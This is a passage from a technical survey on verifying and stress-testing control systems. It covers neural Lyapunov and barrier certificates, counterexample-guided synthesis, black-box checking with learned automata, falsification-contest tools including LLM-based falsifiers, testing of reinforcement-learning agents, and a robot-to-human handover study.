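Most of this work concerns stabilisation, which means bringing a system to a target state and holding it there, for instance keeping a pole upright or a drone hovering.

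### Two kinds of certificate

Reachability tools follow the closed loop forward in time, so their errors build up. A certificate avoids this by assigning every state a number, using a function chosen so that a condition on single steps proves a property for all later time. The invariant for the braking car works the same way, but a person had to supply it. Here, training produces both the certificate and the controller.

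A Lyapunov certificate V proves that the system settles at its target. If f(x) is the state that follows x when the controller acts, the conditions are

V(target) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and V(f(x)) < V(x) at every other state x in the region.

V behaves like the height of a ball in a bowl. If every step takes the ball lower, it ends up at the bottom.

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system reaches the target. A state can satisfy the conditions above and still lie outside this set, because the next step may take the system to a state where the conditions fail. Engineers therefore look for a number c such that the system can never leave the set of states with V(x) < c. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) sets c below the lowest value of V among the states outside the verified region that the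 system could reach in one step from inside it. From a state with V(x) < c, the system would have to increase V to reach any of those states, which the conditions rule out.

A barrier certificate B proves only that the system never enters an unsafe state:

B(start) ≤ 0 < B(unsafe), and B(f(x)) ≤ B(x).

The barrier function B starts at or below zero and never rises, so it can't reach the positive values that mark unsafe states. The system may still run forever without reaching its target.

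### A region that no controller can enlarge

Suppose the state is a single number x, the target is zero, and x grows by half at every step unless a motor pushes it back. The motor can push by at most 1. With x′ as the next state, the system is

x′ = 1.5x + u, where u = −x, limited to between −1 and 1.

The learner proposes V = x² as a certificate for |x| up to 3. At x = 0.8, the motor pushes by 0.8 and the next state is 0.4, so V falls from 0.64 to 0.16. At x = 2.5, the controller commands a push of 2.5, but the motor delivers only 1. The state moves to 2.75 and V rises from 6.25 to about 7.56, so x = 2.5 is a counterexample.

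Further training can't fix this, because the motor is already pushing as hard as it can, and at any x of 2 or more the growth of 0.5x is at least as large as the strongest push. A different certificate for the same region wouldn't help either. Starting from 2.5, x grows without bound under every possible controller, so the learner has to use a smaller region.

The claim for |x| up to 1.9 is true. When x is between 0 and 1, the next state is 0.5x. When x is between 1 and 1.9, the next state is 1.5x − 1, which is positive and smaller than x because 0.5x is less than 1. V therefore falls in both cases, and the same holds for negative states by symmetry. Starting from 1.9, the first step only reaches 1.85, but x is below 1 after six steps.

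A program can find the edge by bisection, checking for different values of ρ whether V falls wherever V(x) < ρ. Here ρ = 9 and ρ = 4.5 fail, 2.25 and 3.375 succeed, and later values approach 4, which corresponds to |x| < 2.

### The loop

The usual name for the procedure is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. In outline:

1. Engineers write down the equations of motion and choose a range of states. They often start from a controller that already works close to the target.
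2. The learner adjusts the controller and the certificate to reduce violations of the conditions on a sample of states.
3. A fast search looks for states where the current pair still violates a condition.
4. The learner adds those states to its sample and trains again. It keeps the old ones, so that repairing one failure doesn't bring back another.
5. When the search finds nothing more, a sound verifier checks every state in the region. If the proof fails, the program trains further or claims a smaller region.

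The search in step 3 is usually a gradient attack like those used on the ACAS Xu networks, so only the controller, not the search, learns from the counterexamples.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, used a single program for steps 3 and 5. Their systems move continuously, so the condition is that V's rate of change is negative. The learner reduces what they call the Lyapunov risk, which is the average over the sampled states of

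max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, rate of change of V at x) + V(0)².

The training loss is zero when no sampled state violates a condition. The solver dReal then searches all the other states for violations. Because it allows a small numerical error, dReal sometimes reports a near-violation as a violation, but this only adds another training example. It never misses a real violation, so if it finds none, the conditions are proved to hold.

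For an inverted pendulum (a pole that a motor balances upright), Chang and colleagues proved that the conditions hold for every state within a distance of 6 from upright, where distance combines angle and angular velocity. Across their examples, they report regions of attraction 300 to 600 per cent larger than those from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method that treats the system as linear near the target.

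The controllers were almost always linear functions, so the neural network served mainly as the certificate. The proofs also leave out a small ball around the target, where V and its rate of change both approach zero and rounding errors make the solver fail. Chang and colleagues call disturbances of that size "physically insignificant". But by their formula the ball has a radius of 0.1 for a two-link balancing robot, and they proved the conditions for that robot only out to 0.5. For this robot and for a ducted fan, they also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

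### Cheap attacks in training and one proof at the end

A slow verifier is a serious obstacle if the training loop must call it every round. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) used only gradient attacks during training and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN afterwards. They built the Lyapunov function V to be positive away from the target whatever its weights are, so they only had to prove that V decreases.

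They also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a chosen box of states, and then took the largest set V(x) < c that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues require that, for every state x in the box,

either V(f(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and f(x) is still in the box, or V(x) ≥ ρ.

Here κ is a small number that sets how fast V must fall. The second option exempts states outside the claimed region. In the example above, with the box |x| ≤ 3, the old condition can never hold, while the new one holds once ρ is reduced to 3.61. The result was similar for a controller trained to fly a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, in a vertical plane. Attacks always found another counterexample under the old condition but stopped finding any under the new one, and the final proof succeeded.

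The new condition also allows larger regions to be certified. Yang and colleagues give the example of a point that starts anywhere in a square and moves a tenth of the way to the target at each step. Their method certifies the whole square, while earlier ones could certify only the largest circle inside it, which has 79 per cent of the area. The gap widens quickly with dimension, and in six dimensions the ball fills only 8 per cent of the cube around it.

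Some of these controllers don't receive the full state. A second network, the observer, estimates it from the sensors, and the proof then has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions. In one such task, the only measurement is a pendulum's angle, and the motor has a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it can't hold the pendulum still at more than about 19 degrees from upright. Earlier studies allowed more than eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal. In another task, a quadrotor keeps a constant height using six lidar distance readings.

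| System | Dimensions | Chang and colleagues: training and checking | Yang and colleagues: final proof only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 26 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 37 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 1.8 hours | – |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | – | 94 seconds |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 25 minutes | – |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | – | 1.1 hours |
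| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | – | 8.9 hours |

(Chang and colleagues list their times without a unit; the table assumes seconds.)

In the two-dimensional tasks, the regions that Yang and colleagues certified contain all the earlier regions they compared them with. They kept the verifier out of training because proofs are slow. A training loop that needed a hundred proofs of the last kind in the table would take 37 days.

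The older results in four and six dimensions are less reliable than they appear in the table. Yang and colleagues write that others have reported errors and reproducibility problems with Chang's method beyond two dimensions. Yang and colleagues also found that DITL, a later tool, had skipped parts of the region when it verified a six-dimensional aircraft model, and that a corrected version failed on that system.

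### Training on the verifier's bounds

Even when attacks find no counterexample, a controller may still be slow to verify because the verifier's bounds on it are loose. Certified training addresses this by using the bounds as the training signal. Bound propagation consists of ordinary arithmetic, so the training program can calculate how each weight affects the worst-case bound and adjust the weights to improve it. If the bound on some part of the state space stays too loose, the program splits that part and trains on the pieces.

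*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) trains on whole boxes of states instead of single failures, so individual counterexamples matter less. It applied this method to controllers with and without full knowledge of the state. A tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), reports that certified training produced a quadrotor model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

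### Why the loop may never end

The loop can't succeed if the claimed region is larger than any controller could achieve, as with |x| up to 3. A person may not notice this in a six-dimensional system, because the only sign is that the search keeps finding violations.

Even when a valid controller and certificate exist, the learner isn't guaranteed to find them. There are infinitely many states, so after any finite number of counterexamples, the next pair may fail at a new one. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017) proved in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* that their version of the loop converges, but they used polynomial certificates. A polynomial's value depends linearly on its coefficients, so each counterexample can rule out a whole region of the remaining candidates. There is no such simple way to measure progress with the weights of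 a neural network.

Other researchers design the certificate or the training to make failure less likely. In continuous time, V can't decrease at a point where its slope is zero, so a certificate with a second dip or a flat spot away from the target fails there. *PolarNet* (2026) uses a network whose structure allows the slope to be zero at only one point.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that earlier training loops could typically only refine a controller and certificate that already worked, and that they depended on carefully tuned starting points. Its method first uses simulated trajectories to expand the training region until the controller and certificate almost work, then refines them with counterexamples.

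### What limits the dimension

The verifier splits the state space into smaller boxes wherever its bounds are too loose, so the number of boxes can multiply with every added dimension, as the number of states does for a model checker. The times in the table grew more slowly than the number of boxes in a full grid would, because many large boxes need no further splitting. But a robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, one angle and one speed per joint, and dividing each into ten intervals would give 10¹⁴ boxes.

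*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a verifier that runs on graphics processors and substantially reduces verification time in tests on six systems. However, the paper concludes that the computation required still grows rapidly with the state dimension and that verification can eventually become intractable.

Another option is to accept looser bounds that take less computation. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) does this for contraction certificates, which show that any two paths of the system move closer together. These certificates are useful when the target is moving, as when a drone follows a route. The risk is that the bounds are too loose to prove a property that does hold.

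### Extracting a program that is easier to prove

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, avoided verifying the network altogether. They trained it by reinforcement learning in the ordinary way and then fitted a much simpler program to imitate it. For an inverted pendulum, the program was a single line:

push = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity.

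A solver then looks for a polynomial barrier certificate for the program. If it finds none, the procedure halves the range of starting states around a chosen point, fits a new program and tries again. Once a proof succeeds, the procedure repeats from a counterexample, which in this loop is a starting state that no proof covers yet and need not lead to a failure. The result is a list of simple rules, each with a region in which it is safe. A pendulum that had to stay within 23 degrees of upright needed three rules.

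Zhu and colleagues found a safe one-line program for a pendulum with a weak motor by imitating a trained network. Training the program directly, with either reinforcement learning or random search, did not produce a safe one.

They produced proved programs for 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables, taking from 41 seconds to 20 minutes. In 1,000 simulated runs per system, the original networks broke the safety condition at least once in eight of the 15 systems, and in 371 runs in the worst case. The proofs cover only the programs, so they protect a network only if the program takes over whenever the network would leave the proved region. The programs alone were slower to settle. In a self-driving task, the program alone took three and a half times as many steps as the network with the program as backup.

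Eighteen variables is more than Yang and colleagues handled, but 16 of them belong to a filter that smooths a signal, and the rules are linear. The certificates also take longer to compute as their degree rises. For a line of eight cars with 16 state variables, a polynomial of degree 2 has 153 coefficients and took the solver about three minutes, while one of degree 4 has 4,845 and took about nine minutes. At degree 8 there are 735,471 coefficients, and the solver did not finish within two hours. A low degree isn't always enough. For the pendulum, degree 2 gave no certificate within two hours, but degree 4 gave one in 23 seconds.

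### Ships that learn from their violations, without a proof

Training on counterexamples doesn't have to end in verification. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026) trained a neural controller to follow international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. The rules they used apply to crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters between two motor vessels in which the controlled ship must give way. It has to make a clear turn within a set time and then remove the danger of collision.

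In each round of training, an optimiser chooses the movements of the other vessel, which must itself obey the rules, and looks for a scenario in which the current controller breaks them. Because a ship that never meets another vessel satisfies the rules trivially, the search first tries to bring about an encounter, and only then lowers the robustness value of the ship's response. Müller and colleagues also converted distances, angles and speeds into times, so that quantities with large numerical ranges don't dominate the score. The controller trains on the most recent 1,024 scenarios.

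In 10,000 random scenarios, a controller with ordinary training followed the rules in 78 per cent of its encounters, compared with 89 to 90 per cent for controllers trained on counterexamples. But those controllers reached their destination in only 44 to 47 per cent of scenarios, compared with 75 per cent for the one with ordinary training. They also had more encounters, so the share of all scenarios with a violation fell only from 4.3 per cent to about 3.5 per cent.

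The difference was larger on scenarios that the search had produced during training, where compliance in encounters rose from 36 per cent to at least 72. This comparison favours the controllers that had trained on such scenarios.

Training ends without a proof that the controllers follow the rules. It stops after 20 million steps, whether or not the search can still find violations, and the trained controllers broke the rules in about a tenth of ordinary encounters. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would need an additional safeguard, and suggest a provable fallback controller as future work.

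### When the equations are wrong

The learner, the search and the verifier all work from the same equations of motion, so more rounds of training won't reveal an error in those equations. In the one-dimensional example, if x actually grows by 60 per cent at each step instead of 50, the controller can stabilise only states below 1.67. The proof of safety covers 1.9, but from there x moves to 2.04 and keeps growing.

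Zhu and colleagues replaced sines and similar terms with polynomials and calculated motion in time steps of 0.01 seconds. They note that using discrete time steps can be a poor approximation for highly nonlinear systems. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, argues that neural certificates and related methods either need an accurate model or fully known, differentiable dynamics, or don't scale to large domains.

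One response is to prove more than the model requires. If engineers know only that the growth factor lies between 1.4 and 1.6, they can require V to fall for every value in that range, which shrinks the region to |x| < 1.67. If an unknown push of up to 0.1 can occur at each step, the limit is 1.8, and the proof shows only that x ends up within about 0.2 of the target. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* allows such disturbances, with a bound that can depend on the state. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) covers unknown effects that stay within a fixed proportion of their input. It trains against adversarially chosen worst-case disturbances, then finds the largest provable region by bisection. A robust guarantee no longer applies if the real disturbance exceeds the assumed bound.

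Engineers can also repeat the synthesis when the real system changes, but someone must first notice the change and measure it. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in a balancing task by 15 centimetres, they synthesized and proved a new program in four minutes. Training a new network of the size they used would have taken at least 25 minutes.

When a system's equations are unknown, a network can learn them from data. Ladner and colleagues describe a contest problem in which a small ReLU network replaces the equations of the planar quadrotor, which also removes the sines and cosines the verifier would otherwise have to handle. A proof about this network applies to the real quadrotor only if the certificate tolerates the network's errors. In the one-dimensional example, the model predicts a move from 1.9 to 1.85, so V still falls there if the prediction is wrong by less than 0.05. But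 the error must stay within its limit at every state in the region, and test data measure it only at the states tested.

In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot has trained mostly in the main corridor. Its learned model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the data contain no forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the robot keep estimating how reliable its model is in each place, and that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified until there is enough data. The proposal is a research agenda, and Delgrange notes that current estimates of model error tend to be conservative and often assume the data already cover the whole environment.

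## Black-box checking: learning a model of the system, verifying it and testing it

The training loops for neural controllers need equations of motion, which engineers either write down or fit to data. For many systems nobody has usable equations, and sometimes the testers don't have the source code either. Black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed in 1999, requires only that testers be able to reset the system, send it inputs and read its outputs. It learns a small model from the observed outputs, and a model checker then uses that model to find inputs to try on the real system.

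### Learning an automaton from queries

The learned model is a finite automaton. It has a list of states and a rule that gives, for each state and input, an output and the next state. (Computer scientists call this kind of automaton a Mealy machine.)

The learner cannot see the system's internal state, so it has to infer the state from behaviour. Two input histories lead to the same state if every continuation produces the same outputs after both. The learner can only try some continuations, so it treats two histories as equivalent until it finds one that produces different outputs. Dana Angluin published the standard algorithm for this in 1987.

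The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The learner runs short input sequences on the system and builds a small automaton that reproduces the outputs.
2. A model checker checks the automaton against the specification.
3. If the checker returns a counterexample, the program runs the same inputs on the system. If the system violates the specification too, the fault is real and the search is over. If it doesn't, the automaton is wrong and the learner corrects it.
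4. If the automaton passes, the program compares it with the system on further input sequences. Any difference goes back to the learner, and the loop starts again.
5. If these tests find no difference, the program stops and reports that it found no violation.

Step 4, known as equivalence testing, is usually the slowest part because each comparison requires a run of the system, whereas the model checker uses only the automaton. Even a crude early model is therefore worth checking, since any counterexamples take little work to find and can be tried as tests on the system.

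### A machine that overspeeds on the third high input

An example is a machine with two inputs, "high" and "low". It overspeeds on the third "high" in a row and on every further "high" until a "low" resets it. The specification is that it never overspeeds.

The learner first tries all six sequences of one or two inputs. The output is normal every time, so the learner cannot distinguish one history from another, and its first automaton has a single state that always gives a normal output. The model checker finds no violation in it.

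The program then compares the automaton with the machine. On high-high-high the automaton predicts a normal output, but the machine overspeeds. The learner now looks at how the machine responds after different histories:

| Inputs so far | Output if the next input is "high" | Output after two more "high" inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | Normal |
| High | Normal | Overspeed |
| High, high | Overspeed | Overspeed |

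The three rows differ, so the refined automaton needs three states. A "low" input always returns it to the first state, and further "high" inputs keep it in the third. The model checker now returns high-high-high as a counterexample, and replaying it on the machine confirms the fault.

In an example this small, the comparison test had already exposed the fault, so the second check added little. The learner does better when the machine's output partly reveals its state. If a warning lamp came on at the second "high" in a row, the learner's first six runs would show that "high" can have two different effects. The learner would then add a second state, explore what follows from it, and reach the overspeed without any comparison tests.

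### What a pass depends on

If the program had compared only sequences of up to two inputs, it would have found no difference and reported no violation, although the machine fails after three inputs. The model checker's result would have been correct, since the one-state automaton satisfies the specification, and the error would have been in the comparison tests.

A random sequence of three inputs exposes the fault one time in eight. If the machine failed only on the twentieth consecutive "high", a random sequence of 20 inputs would expose it about once in a million tries.

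Tests can prove that the automaton matches the system if the system's number of states has a known limit. If the automaton has k states and the system has at most n, any difference between them shows up within k + n − 1 inputs. With two possible inputs, a one-state automaton and a system of at most three states, it is enough to test all eight sequences of three inputs. Raising the limit to 20 states requires over a million sequences, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ if there are six possible inputs. Better test suites are smaller, but their size still grows exponentially with the number of states the system might have beyond those in the automaton.

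Engineers can sometimes justify such a limit for a simple digital device, but not for a car, because its speed and position vary continuously. Passing the check therefore guarantees nothing about the car.

### Turning continuous signals into symbols

Masaki Waga adapted the procedure to physical systems in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020). His tool, FalCAuN, tests models written in Simulink, a widely used program for simulating control systems, and uses robustness values to steer the comparison tests in step 4 towards violations.

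FalCAuN first has to translate continuous signals into a small set of symbols. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, give its settings for a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. Every two seconds, the tool sets the throttle to 0, 50 or 100 and the brake to 0 or 325, giving six possible inputs. It uses the constants in the specification as thresholds for the outputs, so the automaton might record only whether the speed is above or below 120.

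The translation can hide failures. One requirement is that the gearbox must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. ATheNA's developers, working on another tool, reverse-engineered the model and aimed for throttle settings near 35, 0 and 50 per cent. FalCAuN can't hold the throttle at 35 per cent and only passes through that value when moving between settings.

It can also produce false alarms. Suppose the speed must exceed 100 at some point, and it is 95 at both observation times but peaks at 105 in between. The recorded symbols show a violation that never happened. FalCAuN now records the highest and lowest values between observations, which fixes this for simple formulas but not for those with one temporal operator inside another. The contest's independent checker failed to confirm some of FalCAuN's results for this reason.

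Finer symbols would reduce both problems, but they would also multiply the number of states, as in any model checker, and the learner has to explore every input in every state. With 1,000 states and six inputs, that makes 6,000 transitions. FalCAuN also can't handle formulas with very short time intervals. A fuel-control problem in the contest includes a condition that lasts 0.05 seconds, so FalCAuN would have to set the inputs 1,000 times in a 50-second run.

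### How FalCAuN compares with random sampling

The contest is the falsification category of ARCH-COMP. Each tool gets ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers count the successful attempts and average the number of simulations they needed.

FalCAuN does well when violations are rare. One requirement is that the car's speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Random sampling never violated it in ten attempts, while FalCAuN did every time, after 448 simulations. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) shows that the car can barely exceed the limit, since full throttle without braking gets it to only 120.2 in that time. It helps that FalCAuN's six coarse inputs include full throttle with no brake. But random draws from those six would pick that combination ten times in a row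 only about once in 60 million tries, so the learning evidently mattered too.

Learning a model first is wasteful when violations are common. For the requirement that engine speed stay below 4,750 for ten seconds, random sampling finds a violation after about 8 simulations on average, while FalCAuN needs 128. FalCAuN is designed to reuse one automaton for several specifications, which may offset some of the extra simulations, but results for requirements tested separately don't measure that saving.

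### A learned model that keeps the numbers

FReaK, another tool in the 2025 contest, follows a similar cycle of learning, analysis and testing, but its model is numerical instead of symbolic. It uses Koopman linearisation, which adds quantities to the state until the state's motion becomes approximately linear.

Suppose x₁ halves at every step and x₂ increases by x₁². The square makes the system nonlinear. If the model also includes y = x₁² as a variable, then y is quartered at each step, x₂ increases by y, and all three rules are linear. Real systems can rarely be made exactly linear this way, so FReaK fits an approximation from simulations, with at most 20 extra quantities in the contest.

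FReaK then computes the set of states the linear model can reach and uses an optimiser to find the run with the lowest robustness value. It tries that run's inputs on the original system. If no violation occurs, it adds the result to its data, fits a new model and repeats.

The table shows the average number of simulations in successful attempts, when the tools could choose the shape of the input signals:

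| Requirement | Random sampling | FalCAuN | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed below 120 for 20 seconds | No success | 448 | 4.8 |
| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 7.6 | 128 | 2.1 |
| Fourth and fifth cars in a line of five never more than 40 apart | 10.4 | 198 | 3.6 |
| Steam-condenser pressure between 87 and 87.5 near the end of the run | No success | No success | 45.1 |

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ranked FReaK best among the 2025 tools on 20 of 21 requirements. A learned model can therefore make the search far more efficient, provided it describes the motion well. However, FReaK computes its reachable set for the approximate model, so the set proves nothing about the original system. FReaK did not take part in 2026.

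### Reinforcement learning without a model to verify

Many learned searches do not build a model of the system that could be verified. CRLFal, which entered the contest in 2026, uses deep reinforcement learning to choose the inputs step by step. It looks for any violation, whereas the agent in adaptive stress testing looks for a likely one.

CRLFal's main change is to examine the run so far and reward the agent according to how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. This gives the agent more feedback within each simulation than the robustness value of "always", which is the lowest value over the whole run. After one near miss, that value changes only if the system comes even closer to failure.

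In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), CRLFal succeeded in all ten attempts on 15 of 16 requirements for the gearbox and the line of cars, and in eight of ten on the other, although its developers allowed it only 100 simulations per attempt. It did better than random sampling on 13 of the 16. The other three were easy requirements, where random sampling succeeded within about 20 simulations on average and the agent had little time to learn anything useful.

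### Language models as falsifiers

Two recent tools use a large language model to propose the inputs. The first, GLLMPro, also entered the 2026 contest. It gives GPT-5 the specification, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness values of earlier tests. The model suggests up to eight new inputs at a time, and the tool discards any that are invalid or repeated before running the simulator.

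The next table compares both newcomers with random sampling and with Ψ-TaLiRo, which uses Bayesian optimisation, fitting a statistical model to earlier scores to decide where to sample next. All four tools had to hold each input constant between fixed times. The figures are again the average number of simulations in successful attempts, with the success rate in brackets where it was below ten out of ten.

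| Requirement | Random sampling | Ψ-TaLiRo | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed below 120 for 20 seconds | No success | 1,131.7 (5/10) | 30.7 | 1 |
| First gear held for 2.5 seconds after a shift | 20.5 | 10.1 | 40.7 | 36.4 |
| Third gear held for 2.5 seconds after a shift | 1.5 | 4.1 | 13 | 1.7 |
| Car speed below 50 for 8 seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 | 472.2 | 782.2 (6/10) | 53.3 | 316.7 (9/10) |
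| A nested condition on the gaps between cars | 37.4 | 32.2 | 4.5 | 250.9 (7/10) |

Ψ-TaLiRo's low simulation counts are little evidence about Bayesian optimisation, because in the contest it sampled 100 points before it started to optimise. An average of 10 or 32 simulations means that the initial sample usually found the violation, so both CRLFal and GPT-5 did worse than plain sampling on the first-gear requirement. Khandait and colleagues declined to name an overall winner because no tool had a clear advantage over all the others.

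In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published LLM-Falsifier. In addition to the names and the specification, it gives the language model output values from up to ten earlier runs and the moment when each run came closest to a violation. The model proposes one input at a time. With GPT-5 mini, the tool ranked first or joint first against the 2025 tools on 14 of 21 requirements. On six of them, the first simulation in every attempt violated the requirement.

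This is possible because the names let the model use what it knows about the world. In an open model's reasoning about the speed limit of 120, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found the line "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." An ordinary optimiser receives ten unnamed numbers and has no information to guide its search before the first result. GPT-5 nano needed 25 simulations on average and failed in one of ten attempts when the names and the specification were removed from the prompt, compared with 1.4 simulations and no failures when both were included.

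More information in the prompt didn't always help. On the nested condition about gaps between cars, GPT-5 nano succeeded in all ten attempts when it saw only numbers, but in seven with the full prompt. LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of the first-gear requirement. Gears are whole numbers, so the robustness value stays the same over large regions and can't guide the search there. On a neural controller for a levitating magnet, LLM-Falsifier succeeded once in ten attempts, after 97 simulations, while random sampling succeeded every time, after an average of 39.

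Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues stopped each attempt after 100 simulations to save money, so they may understate the success rate on hard problems. But their results may also be too favourable, because the benchmarks have been public for years and the language models may have seen them, or solutions to them, in training. A private system with unfamiliar signal names would be a better test.

The method is also slow. GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds per step on the gearbox problems, so the method makes most sense when a simulation is itself slow or expensive.

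### When a search finds nothing

If a language model searches for violations and finds none, its failed attempts are weak evidence of safety. Part-X, an algorithm in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, tries to provide stronger evidence. It divides the input space into regions, estimates the robustness values in each, and calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of inputs that cause a violation.

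The 2026 results show why engineers should read such intervals carefully. With freely shaped inputs, Part-X found no violation of the first-gear requirement and reported an interval from zero to zero. Yet ForeSee, which uses tree search, found violations of the same requirement in all ten attempts. The two results may be compatible, because the tools used differently shaped signals and Part-X can only estimate the share of violating signals among those of the shape it tried. But an engineer who saw only the interval would probably conclude that the gearbox was safe.

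### Learned models for random systems and trained policies

Basic black-box checking requires that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2023) removed this restriction in *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning*. Their method learns a Markov decision process, and a probabilistic model checker finds the strategy most likely to cause a violation. A single run cannot confirm or refute a probabilistic model, so the method repeats the strategy and applies a statistical test. For example, if the model predicts violations in 20 per cent of runs and only 3 occur in 100, the model is almost certainly wrong and learning has to continue.

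*Differential Safety Testing of Deep RL Agents Enabled by Automata Learning* (Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) tests reinforcement-learning agents trained to play the video game Super Mario Bros. It combines a learned model of the game with testing and statistics, and its statistical guarantees don't require the learned model to be accurate. This approach is sensible because a poor model may lead to poor tests but can't make an agent look safe in a test that the agent fails.

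If the environment can be modelled as a Markov decision process, a model checker can also guide attacks on a trained policy. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens next, so the policy and environment together form a Markov chain. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Dennis Gross and colleagues used this chain to calculate exactly how a distorted observation changes the probability of a chosen event. For example, if a robot normally collides in 2 per cent of runs, and one distortion raises this to 5 per cent and another to 30 per cent, the attacker picks the second. The method only works if the environment is small enough for the model checker to analyse.

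Most testers of trained policies have no such model and work with a simulator. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that wraps the functions that reset the simulator and advance it by a step. A tester can then change the starting state, add noise to the observations or alter the physics without rewriting the environment. The tool works with one agent or several and supports metamorphic testing, which is useful when nobody can say exactly what the correct behaviour is. For a simulated spacecraft, the tester might double the gravity and check that the policy uses more thrust.

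### Coordination failures among several agents

Agents that learn to cooperate can fail together even when each acts reasonably by its own estimates. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) look for starting states in which these estimates disagree. Each agent estimates the total reward that will follow from its best action. Since the agents share a reward, their estimates should be similar. If one agent's estimate is 100 and another's is 20, at least one is wrong.

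DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents and runs a test only if the sum exceeds a threshold. By default, it sets the threshold so that about a tenth of random starting states qualify. Calculating the sum takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation, so rejected tests use almost no compute.

In a task where one agent tells another which landmark to approach, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes, while a genetic algorithm combined with DisQ found 1,008 in 4,444. These agents had trained separately. Gross and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if its reward was as low as those in roughly the worst 5 per cent of random episodes. The results therefore show that DisQ finds poor performance efficiently, but not how many episodes were unsafe or whether bad coordination caused the failures.

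DisQ made no significant difference in a coin-collecting game with separately trained agents, probably because the starting state has little effect on the outcome. In one task with three agents that shared a network, random testing with DisQ selected episodes with fewer failures than random testing alone. DisQ also needs access to the agents' internal estimates, and it uses only the start of an episode, so it misses conflicts that develop later between agents that agree at first.

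## Robot-to-human handover: model checking, simulated agents and a real robot

Most of the studies so far compared a proof with a simulation. Researchers in Bristol and Liverpool added a third source of evidence, trials in which people took objects from a real robot (Webster, Western et al., 2019, *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*). In their method, corroborative verification, engineers check the same requirement by model checking, simulation and physical trials. When the results disagree, the engineers look for the cause and correct whichever model is wrong.

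The robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid torso with arms that helps a person assemble a table by handing over one part at a time. The person signals to start, and BERT 2 picks up the object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the object and pulls gently. The robot then makes three yes-or-no checks:

- Gaze: motion-tracking cameras show the person's head turned towards the object.
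- Pressure: the robot's fingers have shifted, which suggests that the person is taking the weight.
- Location: the cameras show the person's hand on the object.

If all three answers are yes, BERT 2 lets go. Otherwise it must keep hold of the object and end the handover.

### Three answers to one question

Webster and colleagues first compared the methods on handover success rate. They set two targets, 95 per cent for a factory and 60 per cent for a research prototype. A success rate is useful for this comparison because small modelling errors change it but might not change a yes-or-no result.

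The formal model was about 300 lines of code for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. In the model, the person always behaved correctly and the sensors were right 95 per cent of the time, a figure that was a guess. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995 per cent.

The simulation used ROS, a common software framework for robots, and the physics simulator Gazebo. It ran the robot's own control code with a simulated head and hand. Only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mainly because the object often slipped from the gripper, which the PRISM model had left out. The team then had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times. It dropped the object three times, so the simulation had overstated a problem that the PRISM model wrongly omitted.

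For the trials, ten volunteers, eight of whom had experience in robotics, practised until they had succeeded three times in a row and then did ten handovers each. Of the 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. BERT 2 dropped the object twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times, and misjudged the position of the person's hand three times because the cameras had lost track of the object.

### Sensors that could try again

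When Webster and colleagues put the measured sensor error rates into PRISM, the result was still 99.9995 per cent, although they had expected it to be closer to 88 per cent.

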